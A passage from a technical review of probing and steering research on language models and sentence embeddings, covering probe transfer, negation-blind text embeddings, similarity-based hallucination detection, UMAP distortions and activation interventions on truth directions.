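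Probes trained on a model's own answers often fail on new tasks too. Orgad and colleagues tested transfer between all ten of their datasets. Most scores were above 0.5, but they reported the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, which is never below 0.5. A more informative comparison used the lowest logit among the tokens of the exact answer (a logit is the raw score from which a model calculates a token's probability). The transferred probes rarely did better than this baseline, which can be calculated without the model's internal vectors. The probes did transfer between some tasks that require similar skills, such as trivia and questions about film roles.

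Dubanowska and colleagues found almost no transfer from RAGTruth to SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.51, and four other detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.55.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) had more success in *The Confidence Manifold* by training probes on several datasets at once. They used supplied answers and tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs of 0.39–0.66 on three other datasets. Joint training raised the averages to 0.73–0.91 for five instruction-tuned models, but to only 0.50–0.56 for three older GPT-2 models. The GPT-2 models were smaller and had no instruction tuning, so either difference could explain their lower scores.

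On HaluEval, the probes trained on TruthfulQA tended to score wrong answers above right ones, with AUROCs of 0.18 to 0.47. A probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. Cho and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the signal is present but points in another direction. The HaluEval probe may also have learned how that benchmark's wrong answers are written, given the problems Hussain and Kantarcioglu found with the benchmark.

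Studies also disagree about how many dimensions the signal needs. Cho and colleagues found that probes on TruthfulQA worked best with only 2 to 8 dimensions. Bhandari and colleagues reduced Gemma's 2,304-dimensional vectors to the directions with the largest singular values, which are close to the main components of a PCA, and retrained their non-linear probe:

| Dimensions kept | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
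|---|---|---|---|
| 2,304 (all) | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.653 |
| 256 | 0.744 | 0.736 | 0.656 |
| 128 | 0.733 | 0.741 | 0.618 |
| 64 | 0.719 | 0.732 | 0.585 |
| 32 | 0.713 | 0.710 | 0.540 |
| 16 | 0.688 | 0.683 | Not significant |

With 16 dimensions, the probe still worked fairly well on TriviaQA and HaluEval but no longer transferred to PopQA. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that transfer to obscure topics relies on higher-dimensional structure.

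The results do not establish that the transferable signal needs hundreds of dimensions, because the reduction, like PCA, can discard even a one-dimensional signal if it accounts for little of the variation. Cho and colleagues used the labels to choose their dimensions, so they could keep such a signal. Applying their method to Bhandari and colleagues' data and testing on PopQA would show whether hundreds of dimensions are necessary.

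## Ready-made text embeddings as detectors of false answers

The vectors in the last two sections came from language models, whose training task is to predict text. Text embedding models, such as those in search engines, learn instead to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. These models are cheap to run, so researchers have tried to catch false answers by comparing embeddings. The usual comparison is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

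cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

### Why opposite claims can get similar vectors

In training, the model receives a text A, a matching text P (such as a paraphrase), and many other texts. A common loss is

L = −log( exp(s(A, P)/τ) / Σ exp(s(A, D)/τ) )

where s is cosine similarity, D runs over P and all the other texts, and τ is a small constant such as 0.05. The loss is low when A is much closer to P than to anything else.

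Suppose "The drug is safe" has a similarity of 0.9 to the paraphrase "Patients can take this medicine without harm" and 0.2 to each of 100 unrelated sentences. The loss is then about 0.0001, so training would change the model very little. Adding "The drug is not safe" with a similarity of 0.95 would raise the loss to 1.3, and training would reduce that similarity. But a random batch rarely contains a sentence's negation, so a model can usually get a low loss just by matching topics.

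In a simplified example of the effect on similarity, each vector has one entry for the subject, one for whether the sentence affirms or denies the claim, and one for wording.

| Sentence | Vector | Cosine with the first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The drug is safe. | (6, 1, 0) | 1 |
| The drug is not safe. | (6, −1, 0) | 0.95 |
| Patients can take this medicine without harm. | (6, 1, 3) | 0.90 |

The negation is closer to the first sentence than the paraphrase is. Yet a linear probe that uses only the second entry of each vector perfectly separates the negation from the other two sentences. Opposite claims can therefore have very similar vectors that still encode the difference between them. The probe detects negation but can't determine which claim is true, because whether the drug is safe depends on medical facts.

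### Measuring and repairing the insensitivity to negation

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested whether eight recent embedding models rate a sentence as more similar to its paraphrase than to its negation. The data were sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, plus a program-generated negation of the first sentence in each pair. The paraphrase scored higher than the negation in 77% of cases for the closest paraphrases, but slightly less than half the time for pairs that people considered roughly equivalent. In one example, the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" had a similarity of 0.82 to a paraphrase and 0.94 to its negation.

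Cao's repair leaves the embedding model unchanged. The cosine is a sum with one term for each entry of the vectors, so it is possible to calculate how much each entry helps to place paraphrases closer than negations. If v_k is the average contribution of entry k, its weight is

w_k = exp(a · v_k) / Σ exp(a · v_j)

where a controls how strongly the weights differ. On a harder test that combines negation with antonyms, the models had to pick the correct paraphrase from three options. Their average accuracy rose from 59% to 75% with weights learned from 1,000 examples, and 200 examples were enough to reach 74%. Because the vectors themselves stayed the same, they must already have contained usable information about negation.

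Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, retrained an embedding model instead. They attribute the problem to how these models learn word meanings from surrounding text, since opposites often appear in similar contexts. They had GPT-3.5 write negated and hedged versions of about 31,000 sentences, then trained the model to keep each sentence close to its hedged versions ("I will probably go to school") and away from its negated ones. After retraining, the similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39.

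On a search test with pairs of contrasting queries, the model ranked the documents correctly for 41% of pairs, up from 8%, compared with 25% for guessing. However, its average score on general search tasks fell from 43.1 to 35.8. Training a model to separate opposite claims can make it worse at grouping texts by subject, which many users want it to do.

Models that compare captions with images have the same weakness. Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, tested CLIP, which places both in one embedding space. CLIP ranked images almost identically whether the query named an object or put "no" before it (a correlation of 0.94). When the query included "no", CLIP scored images without the object above images with it only 11% of the time.

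The text vectors contained a signal for negation. The direction from an object's name to its negated form was similar for different objects, and ranking images along this direction gave an AUROC of 0.70 for the object's absence. In the full similarity score, however, the signal for the object outweighed the signal for negation. Five CLIP variants with extra training, most of it aimed at negation, still had AUROCs between 0.09 and 0.19. Ranking images by 1 − p, where p is the estimated probability that the object was present, raised the AUROC to 0.89.

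### Embeddings that are sensitive to facts

Negation is only one way to change a claim. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, used a language model to write two versions of each of about 83,000 texts. One kept the facts but changed the style, and the other was a near-copy with one fact changed. For example, a text about a magnesium surface became one about a beryllium surface.

A small embedding model gave the altered near-copy a higher similarity to the original than the faithful rewrite in 99.58% of test cases. Adeola then trained the model with a loss like the one above, using the near-copies as texts to push away from the original. After training, the faithful rewrite was closer to the original in 29% of cases, up from 0.42%. The gap between the two similarities moved in the right direction in 98.5% of cases, but usually not far enough to change which text was closer.

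The rewrites averaged 574 words and the near-copies 116, so the trained model could have learned to prefer long texts. Adeola found almost no correlation between the model's preference and how much longer a rewrite was than the original. This makes length a less likely explanation, but a model could still distinguish rewrites from near-copies by style.

Greater sensitivity to facts had a drawback here too. The new model treated omissions as differences, although a good summary leaves things out. The correlation between similarity scores and experts' ratings of the summaries' factual consistency fell from 0.21 to 0.02.

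Adeola also trained a logistic regression classifier on pairs of embeddings to tell whether the second sentence follows from the first or contradicts it. The classifier was right 87% of the time with the original model's vectors, so they contain much of the information needed for this comparison. Accuracy fell to 70% with the new model's vectors. Adeola does not report a classifier that uses only the second sentence, so part of the 87% may come from wording typical of contradictions.

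All these tests compare one text with another. Even an embedding that was perfectly sensitive to facts would place a false statement next to a faithful paraphrase of it, because both make the same false claim. Detecting a false statement by similarity therefore requires a reliable text to compare it with.

### Detecting unsupported answers by similarity

In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model answers a question using documents from a search engine, and an answer is faithful if the documents support it. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) tested whether low similarity between an answer and the documents reveals that the answer is unsupported. Its embedding score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the answer's embedding and that of the closest document.

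The study sets its threshold by conformal prediction, a method that uses known examples to control how often a detector misses a false answer:

1. Calculate the scores of a set of answers known to be false, and sort them from lowest to highest.
2. To catch 95% of false answers, choose a threshold with about 5% of the scores below it. With 99 false answers, this is the fifth-lowest score.
3. Flag every new answer that scores at or above the threshold.
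4. Count how many faithful answers this rule wrongly flags.

The 99 scores divide the scale into 100 intervals, and a new false answer of the same kind is equally likely to fall into any of them. Five of the intervals lie below the threshold, so the rule catches the new answer with a probability of 95%. The last step is necessary because this calculation does not cover faithful answers.

| Dataset | False answers caught (%) | Faithful answers wrongly flagged (%) |
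|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with answers swapped between questions | 95.8 | 0 |
| HaluEval | 94.5 | 100 |
| RAGTruth | 94.5 | 88 |
| WikiBio | 96.5 | 50 |

Flagging 95% of all answers at random would also catch 95% of the false ones and wrongly flag 95% of the faithful ones. On HaluEval, similarity was therefore no better than random flagging, and on RAGTruth it was only slightly better. Swapped answers are much easier to detect because they are usually about a different subject from the document.

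The rates in the table come from combining embedding similarity, a model that estimates whether the document implies the answer, and a comparison of individual tokens. Embedding similarity alone also flagged 100% of the faithful HaluEval answers, as did OpenAI's larger text-embedding-3-large model. Two of the other rates are based on few faithful examples. The RAGTruth test set had 65, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 94.5%. About 92% of the 238 WikiBio texts were hallucinated, leaving about 19 faithful ones.

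For comparison, Sinha asked a "GPT-4 judge", which was actually the smaller GPT-4o-mini, whether each HaluEval answer was faithful to its document. It wrongly flagged 7% of the faithful answers but caught only 67% of the false ones. When its threshold was set to also catch 67%, embedding similarity wrongly flagged about 78% of the faithful answers. The judge was clearly better, but by less than the gap between 100% and 7% suggests.

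The models are old by late-2026 standards. GPT-3, ChatGPT and other models released by 2023 wrote most of the hallucinated answers, and GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024. A current judge would probably catch more of these errors. Sinha expects similarity to become less useful as models improve, because their mistakes will sound more plausible. The WikiBio result fits this view, since GPT-3 often invented biographical details that had little to do with the source. However, the datasets also differ in task and construction.

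The study tests similarity scores rather than trained probes, so it does not show that the vectors lack information about whether an answer is faithful. Cosine similarity treats the vectors' entries in a fixed way, whereas a probe can learn to ignore the topic and give a large weight to a small difference. Training a probe on the document and answer vectors together would be a better test. On HaluEval, this test would also need a text-only baseline, because the benchmark's wrong answers can be recognizable by their wording.

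### Clusters in UMAP plots

Zavhorodnii, Dehtiarov and Konovalenko (2025), in *A novel hallucination classification framework*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They asked language models for correct and fabricated answers to questions from Natural Questions, then embedded these answers and the dataset's reference answers with a small encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. They reduced the vectors to a few dimensions with UMAP, a method for plotting high-dimensional data. With 100, 300 and 500 samples, the plots for Llama 3.1 showed separate clusters.

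Zavhorodnii and colleagues also measured distances between the cluster centres in UMAP space. For 500 samples, the reference answers were about 2.4–2.9 units from the correct answers and 5.7–5.9 from the fabricated ones. The pattern held with different random seeds. They conclude that such distances could identify hallucinations with high probability, but they do not report how accurately any classifier performs on new answers.

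Estimating that accuracy requires the spread of each cluster as well as the distance between their centres. If two centres are 6 units apart and the points in each cluster are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a threshold halfway between the centres is right 99.9% of the time, compared with 62% if the standard deviation is 10.

The plotting method adds a further problem. UMAP and the related method t-SNE both ignore the labels, as PCA does, but they try to preserve each point's nearest neighbours. For each point i, t-SNE gives every other point j a weight proportional to

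exp(−d² / 2σᵢ²)

where d is the distance between their original vectors. It chooses σᵢ separately for each point, so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. It then moves the points around the plot until their weights there match the original ones as closely as possible. Separating two close neighbours raises the error a lot, but a wrong distance between two points that were already far apart hardly matters.

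UMAP links each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, ten in this study, and adjusts the link strengths to the distances around each point. Linked points then attract each other in the plot, while randomly chosen pairs repel each other.

Both methods can therefore distort the size of clusters and the gaps between them. A tight cluster and a loose one can look equally dense, because each point has its own distance scale. If three tight groups of 100 points lie at positions 0, 10 and 20 on a line, every point's ten nearest neighbours are in its own group. Moving the third group to position 1,000 changes none of UMAP's links or their strengths, so it can affect the plot only through the starting layout. A gap of 6 units in the plot may therefore correspond to a large or a small distance between the original vectors. Repeating the procedure with other random seeds shows that the layout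 is stable but does not correct this distortion.

Even if the original vectors form separate clusters, something other than truth may separate them. The correct and fabricated answers came from different prompts, which could have produced different styles. Answers to the same question share a subject, so a fabricated answer should be close to the correct one. If all the fabricated answers cluster together instead, they probably share some other strong feature, plausibly style.

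In *Experiments with truth using Machine Learning*, Pendyala and Dutta (2024) applied the same encoder to political statements labelled by human fact-checkers and found no such clusters, or any other clear pattern, in PCA or t-SNE plots. A non-linear classifier, trained on equal numbers of true, false and outrageously false statements, was right on 46% of the test statements, compared with 33% for random guessing. Its training accuracy was 89%, so it had mostly learned details that did not carry over to new statements.

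Pendyala and Dutta also trained a classifier on another encoder's vectors to distinguish scientific abstracts written by people from those written by GPT-3. It was 84% accurate, while logistic regression on word counts was 90% accurate. Ready-made embeddings can thus contain a strong signal about how a text was produced, and fabricated answers could cluster together because of that signal.

A linear probe on the original 384-dimensional vectors would show whether Zavhorodnii and colleagues' clusters are useful. All answers to a question should stay in the same data split, and the probe should beat a text-only baseline on new questions. It should then be tested on mistakes that a model made while trying to answer correctly. If it passed the first test but failed the second, it would probably have learned to recognize answers that a model was told to fabricate.

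### Sentence encoders and language models on the same statements

Few studies directly compare probes on sentence-encoder vectors with probes on language-model activations for the same true and false statements. The clearest comparison comes from a baseline used by Azaria and Mitchell, whose classifiers failed on negated statements. They collected 6,084 statements on six topics, then trained a small neural network on five topics and tested it on the sixth. The network took as input either vectors from the encoder BERT or activations from one of two language models. The table gives accuracies for the best layer of each language model.

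| Test topic | BERT (%) | OPT, 6.7 billion parameters (%) | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 53.6 | 81.3 | 92.2 |
| Inventions | 55.4 | 72.7 | 89.4 |
| Chemical elements | 56.5 | 62.0 | 69.4 |
| Animals | 52.3 | 60.6 | 77.7 |
| Companies | 55.3 | 81.2 | 86.6 |
| Scientific facts | 53.0 | 68.2 | 82.5 |
| Average | 54.3 | 71.0 | 83.0 |

About half the statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%, and the BERT classifier did only slightly better. Choosing the best of five layers after seeing the results slightly inflates the language models' scores, but even OPT's worst layer averaged 64%. BERT's low score suggests that the wording contained few cues to a statement's truth that worked across topics, which makes the language models' results more convincing.

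The comparison does not show that sentence encoders in general lack information about truth. BERT is much smaller than either language model and may encode fewer facts. It also was not originally trained to produce sentence embeddings for similarity comparisons. The classifiers were non-linear, so the results do not show how much of the signal a linear probe could find.

The false statements may also have been too easy to detect. Azaria and Mitchell made most of them by taking a property from a random row of the same table, which produced a statement that a whale has "a long, tubular snout". *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, a later study, therefore proposes training such classifiers on true and false sentences with similar perplexity.

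In *Masked by Consensus*, a newer comparison with models of similar size, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) instead trained linear probes to predict from the question alone whether a language model would answer it correctly. The probes used vectors from that model, from other language models, or from Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Probes on the model's own activations did slightly better than probes on the embedding model's vectors for factual questions, and equally well for maths problems.

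The embedding model has no access to the other model's activations, so its success probably reflects the subject and difficulty of the questions. Ashuach and colleagues found that pairs of language models were both right or both wrong on about 75–80% of questions, which lets one model's vectors predict whether another answers correctly. On questions that only one of two models got right, a model's own activations predicted its factual accuracy about 5% better than the other model's did, but there was still no advantage in maths. An embedding model gives no answers of its own, so this test cannot be applied to it in the same way.

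A direct test would run Marks and Tegmark's statements through a modern embedding model and the language model it was built from. The two would be similar in size and share much of their earlier training, so a difference in probe accuracy could show how training for similarity affects the truth signal. Including SONAR would extend the tests of that model to facts outside the text, although its encoder is smaller.

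## Whether the model uses what the probe finds

A successful probe shows that a vector contains information about a property, but the rest of the network may not use that information. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to change the vector and check whether the output changes accordingly. Nellessen did not run this test for correctness in SONAR, but Nellessen's project partner ran it for two other properties, the language of the source sentence and the identity of a single word.

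For the language test, the partner encoded about 300 English sentences and their Spanish translations. The second component of a PCA plot clearly separated the two languages. The difference between the English and Spanish vectors had nearly the same direction and length in every pair. Adding the average difference to an English vector produced almost exactly the vector of the Spanish translation, but the decoded text stayed the same. The source language can therefore be recovered from the embedding, but SONAR's decoder did not use it in this test.

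SONAR's training may explain why. The decoder receives a separate token that specifies the output language, so it rarely needs information about the source language. Duquenne and colleagues also fine-tuned the decoder to produce the same text from random points on the line between a sentence's vector and its translation's vector. The shift from English to Spanish moves a vector along this line. The source language could still matter for an ambiguous sentence. For example, "I'm a bit blue" is about sadness in English, but its literal Spanish equivalent is about colour. The partner did not test whether the shift changes how SONAR decodes such sentences.

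### Turning a dog into a cat

The word test gave the opposite result. The partner encoded short sequences that differed in one word and used underscores as filler tokens. The partner then subtracted one vector from the other and added the difference to the vector of a new text.

| Starting text | Vector added | Decoded text |
|---|---|---|
| `dog a bit dog b` | `_ _ _ cat _` minus `_ _ _ dog _` | `cat a bit cat b` |
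| `dog is happy dog now` | `dog _ _ cat _` minus `dog _ _ dog _` | `dog is happy cat now` |
| `dog a bit dog b` | A shift meant to turn "bit" into "apple" | `dog a likes dog b` |

The first shift came from two sequences that differed only in the fourth position, but it replaced every dog. The second shift came from sequences that kept a dog in the first position, and it changed only the later dog. The decoder clearly uses this information.

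The partner attributed the third result to a decoder bias toward valid text and against putting a noun in place of a verb. But according to the write-up, the shift was the vector for "bit" minus the vector for "apple", which points away from "apple". If that description is correct, the failure is not evidence about whether the decoder has such a bias.

Vector arithmetic on full sentences is less reliable. In an informal test, someone took the vector for "A king is a male monarch", added the vector for a definition of "bachelorette" and subtracted the vector for a definition of "bachelor". SONAR decoded the result as "A kingwoman is a male monarch."

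### Adding, erasing and swapping

Researchers test whether a model uses a property in three main ways:

- **Adding a direction.** They replace the vector x with x + αθ, where θ is a probe direction and α sets the size of the shift. If the model uses the property, its output should change as though the property had changed.
- **Erasing a direction.** They subtract the part of x that lies along the probe direction w, which leaves x − (w · x / |w|²)w. If the model uses the property, it should do worse at tasks that depend on it.
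- **Swapping activations.** They run the model on two inputs and insert an activation from one run into the other. If the output moves towards that of the first input, the activation carries information that the model uses.

Marks and Tegmark used swapping to decide which activations to probe for truth. They gave Llama 2 models a prompt with two labelled example statements, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and asked for a label. They then replaced individual activations with those from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the last statement true. In the 13-billion-parameter model, replacing activations affected the answer at three places: the city's name, the end of the statement including its full stop, and the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. They chose the full stop for their probes because it comes after the whole statement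 but before the request for a label.

A swap replaces everything in an activation, including the city's identity, so it cannot show which information caused the effect. Marks and Tegmark added probe directions to activations to isolate that information.

### The normalized indirect effect

They asked the models to label statements about the meanings of Spanish words "TRUE" or "FALSE". They scaled each probe direction θ so that adding it to the average activation for false statements gave the same probe score as the average activation for true ones. Then they added θ to the activations near the full stop in false statements and subtracted it in true ones.

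Let PD be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the difference between the probabilities of the two labels. For false statements, the normalized indirect effect is

NIE = (PD of shifted false statements − PD of false statements) / (PD of true statements − PD of false statements)

An NIE of 0 means the shift had no effect, and an NIE of 1 means the model labelled the shifted false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled true statements. For example, if PD is −0.6 for false statements, 0.7 for true ones and 0.44 for shifted false ones, the NIE is 1.04 / 1.3 = 0.8. The formula for turning true statements into false ones is the same with the roles reversed.

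In each cell of the table, the first number is for false statements made true and the second for true statements made false.

| Training data for the direction | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, difference of means | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities and negated cities | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
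| Larger | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 1.01 |
| Larger and smaller | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 1.02 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

On the four truth datasets, the difference of means had the larger effect in 14 of 16 comparisons, often by a wide margin in the smaller model. Yet both kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so a direction that is good for reading truth from a vector can still work poorly when used to change it.

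The angle between the two probes' directions may explain the difference. The scaling rule makes the logistic regression shift equal to the part of δ, the difference between the class means, that lies along w. If the model uses δ as its truth direction and its output changes in proportion to the shift along δ, the logistic regression shift has only cos²φ times the effect of a shift by δ, where φ is the angle between w and δ. Logistic regression tilts w away from interfering features, which can make this angle large. An angle of 66° would reduce an effect of 0.77 to 0.13, the gap in the first row.

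The last row makes the other results harder to interpret. Its direction comes from non-factual text, yet the difference of means still changed the models' labels considerably. This may be because true Spanish statements also tend to be more likely. Repeating the intervention on their negated versions, where true statements tend to be less likely, would help show whether the models' labels depend on truth or on how likely the text is.

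More accurate probes did not always have larger effects, either. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding "smaller" statements to the "larger" ones made the probes more accurate on the Spanish statements but cut the effect of the difference of means from 0.71 to 0.26 for false statements. Marks and Tegmark could not explain this.

### Moving a premise

A model could use a truth direction in its later reasoning as well as in its final answer. Schouten and colleagues tested this in *Truth-value judgment in language models* with school science questions. One question is when New York has its shortest period of daylight. The prompt presents two premises as correct, that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in winter there, followed by a proposed answer, either December or June.

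They moved the premises towards "false" in layers 8–14 of Llama 2 13B, then measured where the proposed answer lay along the same direction. The probe gave answers that followed from the premises a lower probability, by at most about ten percentage points, and gave answers that contradicted them a higher one. Logistic regression directions again had a smaller effect than the difference of means.

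The opposite movements are the most convincing part of this result, because all the answers should have moved towards "false" if later tokens had simply copied the added vector from the premises. The effect may be small because the model already learned the science in training and does not depend on the premises. However, the experiment measured probe outputs, not the model's own answers, so it shows only that the direction influences later internal vectors.

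The same probes also responded to irrelevant text. For probes trained without premises, a premise of random characters often changed the output about as much as the real premise did.

### Editing a chess board

In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained a 12-layer model on 94 million online chess games and used linear probes to edit its internal representation of the board. For each position, they found the square the model was most likely to output next and subtracted the probe direction for the piece on it, as if removing that piece. They then added up the model's probabilities for moves that would be legal without the piece.

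After these edits, legal moves received 88.8% of the probability on average, compared with about 41% after edits based on sparse-autoencoder features. These figures appear in the study's abstract as success rates of 88% and 41%, but the unedited model already scored 41.0%. It gave about 60% of the probability to its most probable move, which became illegal when the piece was removed, and most of the rest to moves that stayed legal. The linear edits therefore achieved about 81% of the possible improvement over 41%, and the sparse-autoencoder edits achieved almost none.

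As a control, adding random vectors of the same length left the model's top choice unchanged in 98.75% of cases, compared with 0.05% for the probe edits. So the effect depends on the direction of the shift, not just its size.

Even 88.8% does not prove that the model updated its whole board. The model names a move's starting square first, so an edit that only made it less likely to name the chosen square would also remove most of the illegal probability. One of Davis and colleagues' examples avoids this problem because they edited only Black's pawns, and the model changed which White pawn it moved. After 1. e4 d5, the model gave 75.8% of the probability to capturing the pawn on d5. They edited four squares so that Black seemed to have played e5 instead, which blocks White's e-pawn. The model then gave almost no probability to moving that pawn and 76% to moving the d-pawn. This is only one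 position, but many such examples would be better evidence of a usable board than the average score.

### How interventions can mislead

Erasing a property may also remove information that merely correlates with it. Suppose a vector has one coordinate for grammar and one for coherence. Intact sentences are at (1, 1) and jumbled ones at (−1, −1), because jumbling usually destroys both. The class means differ along (1, 1), and erasing this direction moves all the vectors to (0, 0). If the decoder uses only coherence, its output will still change, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it uses grammar. Adding the direction has the same problem, because it also changes both coordinates. Including grammatical nonsense, such as "The kettle married a Tuesday", at (1, −1) would help separate the two.

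Erasure can also leave too much behind. In the worked example at the start, discriminant analysis found w = (−1.5, 7), while the class means differed by (1, 2). Erasing w leaves the means about (1.37, 0.29) apart, so a new linear probe could find the property again. Erasing the difference of means avoids this. LEACE, a 2023 method by Belrose and colleagues, makes the class means equal with the smallest possible average change to the vectors, after which no linear probe can do better than one that ignores the vectors. But the model may still be using the property even if its output does not change after erasure, because a later layer could use a non-linear trace of the property or a copy of it at another token.

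A large shift can produce a vector unlike those the model normally handles, so even a sensible change in the output could be a reaction to an unnatural vector. In the chess study, small shifts had little or no effect, and shifts more than ten times the chosen size made the model produce nonsense. Trying several sizes helps, as does comparing the edited vectors with those of real texts.

There may also be no single truth axis. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that models do not encode truth and falsehood symmetrically, so moving a vector away from "false" may take it to their third class, "neither". The NIE could not distinguish this from weak evidence of truth. If PD is −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, a shift that makes the two labels equally likely has an NIE of 0.5, not far below several values in the table.

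### Does compression explain correctness?

Even if a model uses correctness information, that does not explain why it would learn this information in training. Nellessen attributes this to compression, because valid text follows rules and therefore takes less information to describe.

The vector needs about 22 bits to specify the word order of a jumbled ten-word sentence, because there are 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders. If the sentence is intact, a decoder that knows English could often work out the order from the words, so marking the text as grammatical would save space.

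SONAR probably does not need to save this space. The version trained with plain autoencoding rebuilt sentences almost perfectly, and Duquenne and colleagues concluded that the fixed vector size is not a hard limit on how much information a vector can hold. The final SONAR's loss also gives reconstruction very little weight, and its denoising term does not obviously reward the encoder for recording damage.

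SONAR also exactly rebuilt nonsense sequences such as `_ _ dog _ _ _`, and began to make mistakes only above about 30 tokens, so text does not have to be valid for SONAR to store it. But these sequences are a weak test of the compression explanation because they are so repetitive that a decoder needs only the word, its position, the filler and the length to rebuild them. Comparing how accurately SONAR rebuilds intact and jumbled versions of the same sentences would be a better test.

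If the decoder does prefer well-formed output, that would not settle the question either, because the decoder's weights alone could hold the rules.

The arithmetic results do not fit the compression explanation well. In "The result of 47 + 35 is 82", the other two numbers determine the answer, so a model that could add would not need to store it. Yet the probes found only a modest signal for addition and none for subtraction or multiplication. Nellessen also suggests that familiarity matters, since ordinary language is much more common in training data than random chess games. Familiarity explains the order of the results at least as well as compression does, though surface cues could also account for some of it.

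### Why language models might learn truth

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues give a more precise explanation for language models in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A model that detects a false claim can predict that the next claim is more likely to be false.

They tested this idea on artificial texts with two facts each, such as a country and its capital followed by another country and its capital. With probability ρ, both capitals are correct. Otherwise, both are random. Knowing whether the first fact is true therefore helps to predict the second capital. With many possible capitals, it saves

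H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits on average. This is 1 bit when half the texts are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Their one-layer model compares the stated answer with the one it has memorized. In simplified form, it adds up four terms:

−(stated country) + (country of the stated capital) + (expected capital) − (stated capital)

For France and Paris, the terms cancel and the sum is zero. For France and Rome, the sum is −France + Italy + Paris − Rome. If these four vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the sum has length 2.

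At this point, a linear probe cannot separate true from false, because the false vectors lie in all directions around the true ones. A normalization step then rescales the whole vector, including its other contents, to a fixed length. Suppose the other contents have length 1 and are at right angles to the sum. They keep that length after a true statement but shrink to 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 after a false one, so a linear probe can tell the two apart. The same step makes the model more confident about the second capital when the first was right.

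In a version with 99% true texts and trainable word vectors, the model memorized the facts within 1,000 training batches. The truth direction appeared only after about 7,500 batches, around the time the model became less confident after false statements. When the same version was trained only on true texts, no truth direction emerged. Small standard language models trained on single-topic English facts went through the same two phases.

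The evidence that real text has this structure is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues used news articles with labels for events that certainly did or did not happen. About 2.1% of the events were labelled as not having happened, and two such events occurred in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. But a sentence saying that an event did not happen, such as "The minister did not resign", can be true, so the result shows that denied events cluster, not that false claims do.

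Their tests on Llama 3 8B are more direct. The correct answer for a fact was about 4.5 times less likely after two false statements than after two true ones. Adding a difference-of-means direction tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false statements. This shift was three times the distance between the class means, so the concern about unnatural vectors applies too. Ravfogel and colleagues describe their mechanism as one way a truth direction could arise, and probably not the only one.

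This explanation gives little reason to expect SONAR to encode factual truth, because SONAR encodes each text separately and does not have to predict the next one. But it might explain the grammar result. If the first half of a sentence is jumbled, the second half probably is too, so a signal for disorder could help the decoder predict each word. How much it helped would depend on how much of SONAR's training text was disordered. If only 1% of texts were disordered, the signal would provide at most 0.08 bits of information per text.

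### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have moved a SONAR vector along the grammaticality direction and decoded the result. A researcher could subtract the average vector of intact sentences from the average vector of their jumbled versions, add this difference to the vectors of new intact sentences, and compare the decoded texts with the originals. The difference has to be averaged over many pairs, because adding the difference from a single pair to its intact sentence would just give the vector of the jumbled version, including everything else that jumbling changed.

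| Decoded text | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The same sentence | The decoder ignores the direction, or corrects the damage |
| The same words with errors of order or agreement | The decoder uses the direction as information about grammar |
| A grammatical sentence with a different meaning | The direction also contains information about content |
| Nonsense, whatever direction the researcher adds | The shift is too large |

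The first outcome would be ambiguous because the denoising objective trained the decoder to repair damaged text. The experiment should therefore also shift the embeddings of jumbled sentences towards those of intact ones. If the decoder uses the direction, it might then put the words into a sensible order more often than it does without the shift.

Shifts of the same length in random directions would be a useful control and would also help in choosing the size of the shift. Informal tests suggest that SONAR's decoding starts to fail when random noise exceeds about half the length of the vector, or when the cosine with the original falls below about 0.9. These two limits agree, because noise half as long as the vector and at right angles to it gives a cosine of 1/√1.25 ≈ 0.89.

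The same experiment would work for sums. If moving a vector from "correct" to "incorrect" changed only the stated answer, the direction would probably reflect more than familiar wording.

### Sparse autoencoders trained on SONAR

Researchers can also use a sparse autoencoder to find features without starting from a labelled property. *SONAR SAEs* (Pochinkov and Darmawan) compared four designs with 16,384 features each on about 10 million SONAR vectors. Its main model has 131,072 features and uses 64 of them for each sentence.

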